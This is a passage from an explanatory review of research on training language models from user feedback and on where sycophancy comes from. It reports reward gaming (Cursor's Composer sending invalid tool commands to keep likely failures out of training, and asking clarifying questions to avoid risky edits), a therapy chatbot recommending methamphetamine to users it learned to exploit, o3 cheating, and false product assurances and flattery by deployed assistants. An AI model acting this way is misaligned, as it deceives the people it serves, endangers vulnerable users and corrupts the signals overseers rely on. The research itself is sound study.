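where f is the average feedback from its own users, η is how strongly it responds to them, and λ pulls it back towards the centre. The main simulation used η = 0.05 and λ = 0.01. Suppose a model starts at 0 and its audience averages 0.32, which is what a 90/10 split produces here. It moves to only 0.016 in the first round, but with the same audience it would eventually settle at 0.05 × 0.32/0.06, or about 0.27. In the full simulation, the audience changes too. A model that has moved right attracts more right-leaning users, whose feedback moves it further.

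Small random differences at the start mostly determined where the models ended up. The models drifted apart only when users cared enough about political fit and the models responded strongly enough to their users. The simulation leaves out quality and price, keeps users' own opinions fixed, and assumes that each company trains only on its own audience. Nobody has tested whether people would notice the differences between the two trained copies and choose between them on that basis.

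It is debatable whether these models learned the wrong lesson. A model that learns Democrats' preferences from Democrats is right about that group, but it errs if it then assumes everyone shares those preferences, including the 10% of its users who disagree.

### What the failures had in common

Four conditions account for most of these failures:

| Condition | Where it occurred | How it misled the system |
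|---|---|---|
| Users cannot see the outcome | Failed bookings, customer service | Sincere approval went to failures |
| Ratings come before the consequences | Therapy chat, advice about risky activities | Later harm never affected the score |
| Some groups give unrepresentative feedback | The gameable 2%, the 90/10 audiences | The system adapted to one group's reactions |
| The system influences its own teachers | Advice that changed what users did, models that attracted like-minded users | The system could change the feedback as well as its answers |

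All four could apply to the founder. She can't see whether customers will come, she rates the review before she finds out, people who ask for a review may be unusually attached to their plans, and praise may make her like her own plan more.

A remedy for one condition may not help with another. Asking the founder again a year later would help with the second condition, but a customer who never sees the database will know no more about it in a year. Törnberg and colleagues suggest combining feedback from different audiences, which in a small experiment reduced disagreement between the two copies from 32% of questions to 4%. But Williams and colleagues had already combined feedback from the gameable 2% with feedback from everyone else, and their model still learned to treat the two groups differently.

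Combining feedback from different users works best when the model has no information about who is asking. When Törnberg and colleagues labelled each user in a balanced audience as a Democrat or a Republican, the trained Mistral model gave the two groups different answers to about a fifth of new questions.

The decline in telephone support doesn't fit any of the four conditions, because it happened even when the model learned from true outcomes. Accurate feedback about one kind of task can still damage performance on another.

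### Lost knowledge or changed conduct

A model that gives bad advice after training may have lost the ability to tell good advice from bad, or it may still have that ability and give bad advice anyway. Kongsilp's shopping results mostly concern the models' habit of finishing or not finishing purchases. Learning from true outcomes made the models finish far more purchases, but hardly improved how well the purchases matched the requests. The collapsed models bought too little to show whether they could still choose well. Training changed only the adapter, so removing it would bring back the original model, but users would be dealing with the model and its adapter together.

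Törnberg and colleagues' results are also ambiguous, because they asked each copy for its own answer but never asked what Democrats or Republicans would say. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, argue that models adapt their political answers to the person they infer is asking. If so, the copy with a Republican audience may have learned to expect Republican users without getting worse at predicting what Democrats think. Asking both copies to predict each party's answers would help settle this.

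*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. It tested the factual claims of shopping assistants trained to maximize customers' immediate satisfaction, like the ordinary assistant in the hindsight experiment described earlier. When the assistant's information showed that a product lacked a feature the customer wanted, Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had it 12% of the time before training and 68% afterwards. When the information was missing, false assurances rose from 21% to 85%.

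To find out whether the assistant had become confused, Liang and colleagues also asked it multiple-choice questions about the product and recorded the probability p that it gave to a claim being true. They then calculated

1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between p and whether the assistant made the claim to the customer. A result near 0 means that its claims follow its private estimates (or consistently reverse them, as a systematic liar's would), and a result near 1 means that they have little to do with each other. They concluded that the assistant had become less committed to reporting the truth, more than it had become confused about it. However, the facts were usually in front of the assistant, which makes them hard to lose. Knowledge of what is good for a person has to come from the model's own weights, and may be easier to damage.

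The therapy chatbot is the best test of whether a model still grasps a value that feedback has taught it to violate. After training, Williams and colleagues asked it whether recommending drug use was ever excusable, and it said never. When a user it had no notes about asked about trying methamphetamine, it advised strongly against it. When the researchers added two lines describing the user as dependent on the chatbot and inclined to believe whatever it said, it recommended the drug. So the model could still state the value and apply it correctly, but it did not follow the value when advising the people it had learned to exploit.

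That resembles o3's cheating, but o3 admitted that its plan went against the user's wishes, whereas the chatbot usually defended its advice. When Williams and colleagues had it write out its reasoning before replying, which it had not done during training, the reasoning almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. According to the notes in one test, thousands of doctors were certain the drug would kill him. The chatbot advised against taking it in only one of 20 attempts, and in another it reasoned that he would die without the drug.

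Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so the model could have added the excuses after it had already decided. If the excuses did affect the decision, training had damaged the model's ability to apply the value for some users but not for others. An examiner who asked only general questions, or who posed as an independent user, would have found nothing wrong.

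## Deployed systems that were trained on their users' reactions

In most of those experiments, language models simulated users with preferences chosen by the researchers. Companies have also trained products on real people's reactions, but how directly those reactions shape the training varies. A code editor can be trained with every accepted suggestion as a reward, while Meta's character chatbots learn mainly from paid annotators, and users' reactions only help select training examples.

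The best-known early case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016 and advertised as getting smarter the more people talked to it. Within a day it was posting racist abuse, and Microsoft took it offline. Some of the worst posts came from users telling Tay to repeat after them, so it is unclear how much it had learned. Meta was more cautious with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot it opened to the American public in August 2022. Users could mark a reply as good or bad and say what was wrong with it, and Meta used this kind of feedback to train a later version instead of letting the chatbot change as people talked to it.

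### Code that people keep

Cursor's Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer either accepts it with a keystroke or carries on typing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

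0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model does best by staying quiet unless it expects at least a 25% chance of acceptance.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same amount of typing, programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so most of the improvement came from leaving out suggestions they would have rejected. Knowing when people would rather not be interrupted is a small part of knowing what they want, but it would be hard to learn from finished code.

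A programmer may accept code and delete it an hour later, so GitHub counts the characters that programmers keep as well as those they accept (*The road to better completions*). Cursor does something similar with Composer, its model for larger edits. In a live comparison, Jackson and colleagues found that edits by the retrained Composer stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and that dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

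Composer also learned two ways of avoiding bad scores. Cursor had been discarding any example in which the model sent an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer began sending invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of its training. It also began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Engineers saw the share of responses with edits falling and changed the reward.

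Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks work less well on real users than in a simulation, because people trying to get something done are less forgiving. That seems right for a coding agent that stops writing code. It is less reassuring in the founder's case, because she has no complaint about her flattering review.

### Whether people come back

Slingshot AI trained its mental health chatbot, Ash, on predictions of how users would behave. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that makes 39 predictions about what a user will do after a reply, such as whether the user will agree with it, report an insight, complain, or return within some number of days. The score for a reply is a weighted sum of these predictions. By changing the weights, the researchers could see how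 different goals would affect simulated conversations before trying them with real users.

A separate model estimated what share of users would return. Choosing replies only by whether users were predicted to return raised this estimate by 0.78 percentage points, and choosing them by a mixture of 26 predictions raised it by 1.54. Rewarding only the user's agreement with the chatbot raised it by 1.47, almost as much as the mixture. Users of that version also wrote shorter messages and showed fewer signs of distress. Zhu and colleagues interpret the fall in distress as people disclosing less, not feeling better.

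Retention alone would hardly have distinguished the mixture from the version that got people to agree with it. One weighting that penalised long messages from users did even better on retention, but Slingshot did not release it. Zhu and colleagues say they chose the released version by their own value judgement, after people had read its simulated conversations. The company therefore used users' behaviour to make the predictions but decided for itself which of them were worth pursuing.

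In a three-week trial with about 6,700 users in each group, the new version raised the share of users who returned after a day by 2.15 percentage points and the share who returned after a week by 2.60 points. Users also expressed more insight, positive feelings and agreement. The trial did not measure their symptoms. Earlier research found that people who used Ash more tended to improve more on a depression questionnaire, but people may keep using a chatbot because they are improving for some other reason.

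### Hearts and goodbyes

Meta's general assistant, Meta AI, lets users add a heart to a reply, which they do for about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts. Across ten versions of the assistant, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users tried each version.

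Han and colleagues then trained three copies of a model on helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, varying only the weight given to predicted hearts. Each copy answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
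| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 28%, from about 100 to 128 in every 100,000 messages. People often add a heart as they close a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have one. Such a heart is usually a reaction to the conversation that is ending, but the model learned from it to end conversations. When one user typed gibberish, the most heavily trained copy said goodbye again and again.

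Both copies that had trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one example, a user says the day is going badly. The ordinary reply asks what is on the user's mind, while the reply with the higher predicted score says that tough times are temporary and lists some resources. A system that trains on hearts may have less to learn from because it asks fewer questions.

The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores. Han and colleagues relied on the other two rewards to compensate. They say the training maintained helpfulness, which is fair for the middle copy but not for the one that gained 28%.

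### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that when a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

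OpenAI trains its models on a combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

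OpenAI does not give the weights, but invented numbers can illustrate how this might happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid review of the business plan 1 point above a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering one 2 points higher. If ratings have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, flattery scores higher overall when

2w > 1 − w,

that is, when w is above one third. A change that raises w from 0 to 0.2 leaves candour ahead, and so does another change of the same size. Both together raise w to 0.4, and flattery wins. Someone who tested the changes one at a time would find nothing wrong.

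OpenAI tested the finished update on a small number of users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back each day. But such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and how much people use the product. The update had been trained on much the same kinds of reactions, so the good results mainly confirmed that the training had worked. OpenAI's other tests also looked good, but none of those it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The main warning came from staff who spent time talking to the model. Some said it felt slightly off, and the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it was too eager to validate people, but OpenAI released it anyway.

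Users complained immediately. Two days after the release was complete, OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives before every conversation, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. So users helped expose the mistake as well as contributing to it. A thumbs-up is a reaction to one answer, while the people who complained had seen many flattering answers and could explain what was wrong with them. They may not have been typical users, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries call them the most vocal ones, but the company learned more from their complaints than the model had from the ratings.

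If the emergency instructions reduced the flattery, as OpenAI intended, that would suggest the model could still distinguish candid answers from flattering ones, and that the ratings had only changed which kind it gave unless instructed otherwise. OpenAI published no measurements of the instructions' effect, so this is weaker evidence than the tests of the therapy chatbot.

The new signal was probably not the only cause. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that OpenAI restored a version that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also called too sycophantic. Users' choices had also shaped GPT-4o before April. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), reports that ChatGPT showed people pairs of answers millions of times a day and that OpenAI trained the model on their choices between them. Early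 versions with a lot of this training improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. Some staff warned that relying too heavily on such signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using them because the model was popular.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testers, and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when users liked it. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Long-term satisfaction is hard to measure. Whether users return each day covers a longer period than a thumbs-up, but the flattering version did well on that measure too.

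GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. It was less validating, and some users found it cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, in a message that linked to a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI took users' liking for GPT-4o's warmth into account when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that people can now adjust the newer models' warmth.

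People who miss that warmth don't necessarily want flattery, since a kind adviser can still say that the figures are unsupported. A thumbs-up for a warm, flattering answer doesn't show which quality the user liked. A warmth setting gives clearer information because users can state their preference for warmth separately from any preference for flattery.

### Why Meta relied on annotators

Meta also lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of the model behind these characters, eight of which Meta deployed after the public launch in July 2024. The stated goal was engagement. Nie and colleagues tested each new model for a week against the version then in use, measuring how regularly people used it (breadth) and how much active users used it (depth). Seven of the eight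 deployed models did better than the version they were compared with, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

These figures are not evidence that the models understood people better. Breadth rose by 1.7% when the characters gained the ability to draw pictures on request. It rose another 2.1% with the next version, which could send pictures without being asked and included other improvements. A character also scores well if it keeps a lonely person talking for an extra hour, whether or not that helps the person.

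How well the model follows a character's description is more relevant, because the description states what the character's creator wants. When staff and other testers mildly provoked the characters, a language model classified the second generation as breaking its instructions in 26.6% of cases and the eighth in 5.8%. The rate fell less on a broader set of tests, from about 27% in the first generation to 16% in the fifteenth.

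The seventh generation had already reached 7.5% before the public launch, so the public's reactions can't explain most of the larger fall. Nie and colleagues attribute the improvement to trained annotators, who chatted with the characters, marked replies that didn't fit the character's description and rewrote them. This is still interactive learning, but the annotators were told what to look for and had no reason to reward a reply for ending a conversation pleasantly.

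Meta did try to learn from users. Nie and colleagues trained models to predict whether a person would continue the conversation, add a heart, give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or write a comment. They concluded that these predictions were unsuitable as direct rewards, for several reasons:

- People tended to skip the thumbs-up when a character asked a useful clarifying question, and give it to the final answer. The prediction therefore favoured long answers over questions.
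- People often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when characters were thanking them or wishing them good night.
- Some uses, such as romantic role-play, had a different ratio of positive to negative reactions from others, such as making images. A model could predict reactions by recognising the type of conversation and ignoring the quality of the reply.
- A person's mood earlier in the conversation affected the prediction more than it should have, compared with the latest reply.

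Composer learned to ask too many clarifying questions, whereas a character that trained on thumbs-up would probably ask too few. Programmers and people chatting for fun may differ in how much they like questions, but the way a company turns reactions into rewards can produce both results even without such a difference.

Meta ultimately used only the predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation and whether they would give a thumbs-up, and only as additional scores when it selected replies for training. The main reward came from annotators' choices between replies, but this did not prevent every failure. On conversations with users, the reward model scored the twelfth generation's replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, far more than usual, but on internal conversations only 43.7% of the time. With real users, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and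 colleagues concluded that they had trained the model past the point where the reward model was reliable, and afterwards treated any rate above 65% as a warning.

### Old conversations and new ones

One of Meta's experiments comes close to the fair comparison between a model that learns from its own conversations and one that learns from another model's. Nie and colleagues trained two versions of the same starting model. One practised on users' recent conversations with the latest model, and the other on conversations with earlier models. In a live test, the first version had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. However, a reward model scored the practice replies, so neither version learned from how people reacted to them. The newer conversations may also have covered different topics.

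The reward models went out of date quickly. One trained on annotators' choices up to September 2024 matched 72.5% of the choices in the September batch but only 57.2% in October's, where guessing would get 50%. After Meta added the October data, the figure for that batch rose to 72.1%. People's values are unlikely to have changed in a month. The characters' replies had changed, and the users and their topics may have changed too. The result still gives limited support to continual learning, because a model of which replies people prefer may need new examples as the replies change.

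None of the live tests kept a group of users on the original characters for the whole nine months, so the combined effect of the repeated updates is unknown. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that the growth in engagement over that period was not entirely due to the models. OpenAI changed too many things at once for outsiders to isolate the effect of the ratings. Han and colleagues did have a proper control and showed that training on hearts produces more hearts, but they did not ask whether any of their three copies had become better at judging what users value.

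Developers' public statements leave much of this open. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company does not aim to hold people's attention but does track whether they return. Four months later, Altman wanted "better use of user signals", according to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*. In 2026 Cursor said it was exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, trained on how their programmers work. That year, Nie and colleagues called using such signals in reinforcement learning an open research question.

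Companies also decide which results to release. Han and colleagues removed the numbers from their chart of predicted and actual hearts, and Slingshot does not disclose which model it deployed. OpenAI explained its update after a public embarrassment, and much of what is known about the internal warnings comes from reporters who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. If a product became slightly too agreeable and its users were content with it, there would probably be no public record of the change.

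## Where the pull towards agreement comes from

OpenAI partly blamed users' thumbs-up ratings for GPT-4o's flattery, but the earlier version it restored also flattered people. The ratings may have strengthened a habit the model already had. If so, no longer training on them would remove only the flattery they added.

### The case for blaming ratings

The best-known evidence against ratings comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). They first showed that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta flattered users in similar ways. The assistants were more positive about an argument when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. One of the assistants, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake 98% of the time when a user questioned a correct answer.

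All five had learned from human feedback, so the researchers examined 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public set of human preferences collected by Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and how well they matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then used a statistical model to predict from these features which answer the rater had picked. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be picked, and no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6 percentage points.

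Sharma and colleagues found that some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. But when they used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two forms became rarer. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began. The researchers concluded that people's preferences were one cause among several, though later papers often cite their paper for the simpler claim that preferences are the cause.

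### When agreement is the right answer

Raters who prefer agreeable answers may be rewarding assistants for agreeing with users who are right. If a founder says that relying on a single supplier is risky, a good adviser will agree with her. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts only unwarranted agreement as sycophantic.

Their grader, a language model, first labels each claim the user makes, for example as valid, invalid, unsupported or contested. It then rates the reply on a seven-point scale from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). A reply counts as inappropriate agreement if it fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting. Sympathy for someone whose boss shouted at them doesn't count, because nothing suggests the claim is false.

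Three of the researchers also labelled 299 replies, and the grader matched the majority on 92% of them. In all 24 disagreements, the grader labelled the reply as inappropriate agreement and most of the researchers did not. Its absolute rates are therefore probably too high, but this should affect comparisons between conditions less.

### Three groups of raters

The Meta team applied this grader to three sets of human preferences, including the one that Sharma and colleagues used. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

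| Preferences | Who chose between the answers | Overall gap | Gap on valid factual claims | Gap on invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the role of the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public site, comparing models | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries, for a project on diverse values | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

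In HH-RLHF, the preference for agreement was much stronger when the user had a fact right than when the user made an invalid moral claim. Some of what Sharma and colleagues found in those data was therefore probably a preference for warranted agreement. This doesn't explain the Chatbot Arena results, where the preference for agreement was stronger for invalid moral claims. Such a claim might be that a negligent landlord deserves a campaign of fake reviews.

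The −2.3 for Community Alignment may not show a real preference for correction. The researchers report results for any group with more than 100 comparisons. A group with about 100 comparisons, and the same share of ties as the whole dataset, would have a standard error of about 5 points.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the datasets differ partly because the raters had different roles. A visitor to Chatbot Arena chooses the reply they personally like, while an annotator for Community Alignment may be thinking about values in general. This fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that bias is greatest when people rate answers to their own prompts, as a product's users do. But the datasets also differ in their topics and answers, so the effect of the raters' role is uncertain. An experimenter could isolate it by showing the same pairs of answers to people given different instructions.

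### Following models through training

Preference data can show what raters reward, but not when a model becomes sycophantic. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of small open models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3) at every major stage of training. After pretraining, a model goes through supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate examples of good answers, and then preference training, where it learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

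The researchers used three existing tests. In the first, a user pushes back on a correct answer with increasingly elaborate objections. In the second, a user describes their beliefs and asks which of two opinions the model supports. The third scores open-ended advice on whether it comforts the user, is indirect and accepts the user's assumptions. The table gives the average percentage of sycophantic responses across the three families.

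| Test | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | 67.8 | 54.9 | 52.3 | 52.1 |
| Opinions | 71.7 | 85.4 | 88.5 | 92.9 |
| Advice | 47.2 | 78.3 | 78.6 | 78.4 |

Preference training raised sycophancy by an average of 4.2 points in four of the nine combinations of model and test, but the average change across all nine was about 0.3 points. The largest increase late in training, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on opinions, came after preference training, during reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check.

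The jump in the advice test is harder to interpret. Pretraining doesn't specifically teach a model to comfort people, so part of the increase may come from learning to act as an assistant, and some of that comfort would be warranted under Meta's standard.

Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data. They compared a model's internal activity when it agreed with a user and when it disagreed, and treated the average difference as a "sycophancy direction". Shifting the activity in this direction made SmolLM3's and Tülu 3's answers clearly more sycophantic but hardly changed OLMo 3's. They then measured how strongly each training example activated the direction.

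On average, examples from supervised fine-tuning and preference training scored about the same. But supervised fine-tuning used 7 to 43 times as many examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets for every model came from that stage. Those datasets were full of words like "pleased", "glad" and "fun", so the direction may partly measure cheerfulness. Preferred answers scored higher than rejected ones in all three families, so the preference data did favour agreement, although training on it had little effect overall.

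### Believing a claim and giving in to an objection

Earlier researchers disagreed about whether models are sycophantic before post-training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that those researchers were measuring two different behaviours. A model may defer to a claim that appears alongside the question, such as "I think the answer is B", or it may abandon its own answer after the user objects.

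They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of models from five families. For each question, they calculated how far the model's own answer a was ahead of a suggested answer x:

lead = log(p(a)/p(x)).

The push is how much a claim in favour of x reduces this lead. The model switches to x only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 and the suggested one 0.2, a lead of 1.1. A push of 1.5 changes its answer. If training raises the probability of the correct answer to 0.95 and lowers that of the suggested one to 0.01, the lead becomes 4.6 and the same push no longer changes the answer. The trained model looks more independent even though the claim reduces its lead by as much as before.

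Post-training made leads about 2 to 20 times larger, often with little change in accuracy, but deference to claims was present from the start. Every model that had only been through pretraining gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who was usually wrong. In 196 of 200 comparisons between two statements, the one with more influence before post-training also had more influence afterwards. Some of this influence did not come from trust, because merely mentioning an option also made the model more likely to choose it.

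Models mostly began giving in to objections in post-training. When the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", models that had only been through pretraining largely kept their answers. Post-trained models gave up correct answers more often, even when they had been equally certain, and this was already true after supervised fine-tuning. They gave in still more often when the user named an alternative. "I think the answer is X" changed between 12% and 52% of their correct answers when it came before the question, and between 61% and 100% when it came as a reply. Most of these models switched nearly as often when confident as when unsure, which suggests that they were complying with the user rather than weighing evidence.

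These results seem to conflict with the pushback test, in which models abandoned most of their correct answers after pretraining alone. Both studies tested the same pretrained model, Llama 3.1, from which Tülu 3 was built. Yao and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 usually kept its answer after a bare objection but switched about half the time when the user named an alternative. The objections in the pushback test could name an alternative and add reasons and citations, and the model changed its answer 59% of the time. The type of objection may explain most of the difference between the results.

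The Meta study and the two studies of training stages all found that a general preference among raters for agreement is not the main source of sycophancy, and that the effect of preferences depends on the data and the training recipe. In both studies of training stages, preference training made Tülu 3 less likely to give in to objections and an OLMo model more likely to. But the models were small, and Yao and colleagues tested only single-letter answers, which are very different from a review of a business plan.

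### Learning to agree by imitation

Supervised fine-tuning also seems to set many of the opinions a model expresses. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models the same questions throughout post-training, such as whether to stop immigration. Fine-tuning one Llama model on WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, raised the share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, instead raised the share of supportive answers by 15 points.

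Standard preference training usually changed these positions much less, with exceptions such as a 27-point increase in support for action on climate change with one method. The researchers attribute the small changes to ordinary datasets, in which the preferred and rejected answers mostly differ in style. To test this, they wrote pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. A method that trains directly on such pairs then raised support for immigration by 53 points, but ordinary RLHF, which penalises a model for moving far from its starting point, still had almost no effect.

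Raters' preferences can change the values a model expresses if the raters choose between answers that differ in values, such as a flattering review and a candid one. Bhatia and colleagues measured only the positions that models expressed, and a model that becomes neutral about immigration may still be able to describe accurately what each side thinks.

Imitation can also produce sycophancy as a side effect. For *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the assistant's side of 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style while trying to keep the content the same. They then fine-tuned five models on these conversations, without using ratings. The warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals' on questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories. When the user stated a false belief,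 the difference was 11 points.

Two of the models were also trained on a cold version of the same conversations, and their error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original models. The likely cause was therefore the warm style rather than fine-tuning in general. Most of the warm models scored as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the training probably changed how they answered people more than it changed their knowledge. The models had apparently learned to associate kindness with agreement. They may have learned this from earlier feedback, since they had all been through post-training before the experiment.

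### Instructions for automated judges

Developers increasingly use language models instead of people to rate answers, and they have to tell those models what to reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write marking schemes for desirable qualities such as supportiveness and empathy. Their request did not mention sycophancy, but Claude's scheme for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

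They chose 20 qualities that were especially likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. For each, they trained one copy of a small Llama model with a judge that rewarded the quality and another with a judge that rewarded its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the first group agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases and the second in 36.9%, a difference of 2.95 points. With a neutrally instructed judge, the rate was 37.9%, so rewarding the chosen qualities added about 2 points.

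The difference was only 0.34 points after ten steps and was still growing when training ended, so a longer run might have made it larger. But the researchers deliberately picked qualities that would cause trouble, and 20 qualities chosen at random moved the results in both directions. The experiment shows that training on a reasonable-sounding instruction can make a model sycophantic without any human rater preferring sycophancy, but it doesn't show how often developers write such instructions.

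### Profiles and memory

A model can also become more sycophantic without any further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a message containing a doubtful claim, with or without a paragraph about the person making it. When the paragraph came directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by 6.97 points on average. It rose for every model, and the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A paragraph about somebody else had little effect.

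A long conversation about science and mathematics slightly reduced inappropriate agreement. Conversations that revealed a personality raised it by about 2 points, even when the personality was someone else's. The personal profile also had less influence when a long conversation separated it from the message. The position of an assistant's notes about a user may therefore matter as well as their content.

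The people in this experiment were fictional, and the researchers wrote each message to exploit something in the person's profile, such as expertise in an unrelated field. They say the effects are probably larger than in ordinary use, where people reveal themselves less clearly.

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) used real conversations from 38 American students, who spent two weeks asking a chatbot whatever they would normally ask one. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas based on Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

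A memory profile compiled from a student's conversations raised this rate by 45 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. The conversations themselves raised it by only 12, 2 and 4 points for the same models. Jain and colleagues point out that the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may have mattered more than the profile's contents. Llama 4 Scout showed the opposite pattern, and neither the profile nor the conversations changed the rate significantly for GPT 5.1.

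Unrelated conversations also made some models more agreeable, by up to 15 points, whereas the science conversations in Meta's experiment had the opposite effect. So extra text can change how readily a model agrees even when it contains nothing about the user. In the founder's case, an assistant might praise her plan because its notes describe her as sensitive to criticism, or just because it has notes and an instruction to use them. Removing thumbs-up ratings from future training would not fix either problem.

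### Asking the people concerned

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, object that researchers call answers sycophantic without finding out how people perceive them. None of the measures they reviewed included people's perceptions. They suggest a more neutral term such as "agreeableness bias" for studies that don't measure this, partly because sycophancy is hard to distinguish from legitimate personalisation.

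The objection also applies to most of the later evidence here, which relies on language models or answer keys to identify sycophancy. This does little harm for questions of fact. If a user believes a false claim about a medicine, agreeing with it is a mistake whether or not the user minds. But whether an assistant should tell a founder every weakness in her plan today depends partly on what she wants. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't extend to questions of advice, taste or values that have no reference answer.

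Jain and colleagues asked each student to rate how closely explanations of political issues matched their own views. The students did not know which explanations drew on their conversations. On average, giving the model access to the conversations made no significant difference to the ratings. The match was closer when the model could accurately infer the student's politics. So in this case better knowledge of a person went with more mirroring, though the students did not say whether they wanted it.

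Researchers who ask people about flattery would also have to ask them again later, as in the comparison of shopping assistants, and tell them what the assistant had left out.

### Dividing the blame

These experiments suggest which causes matter more, and where, but their figures cannot be added up to show how much each cause contributes. Some figures measure how often raters choose the more agreeable answer, while others measure how often a model agrees. The causes may also strengthen one another.

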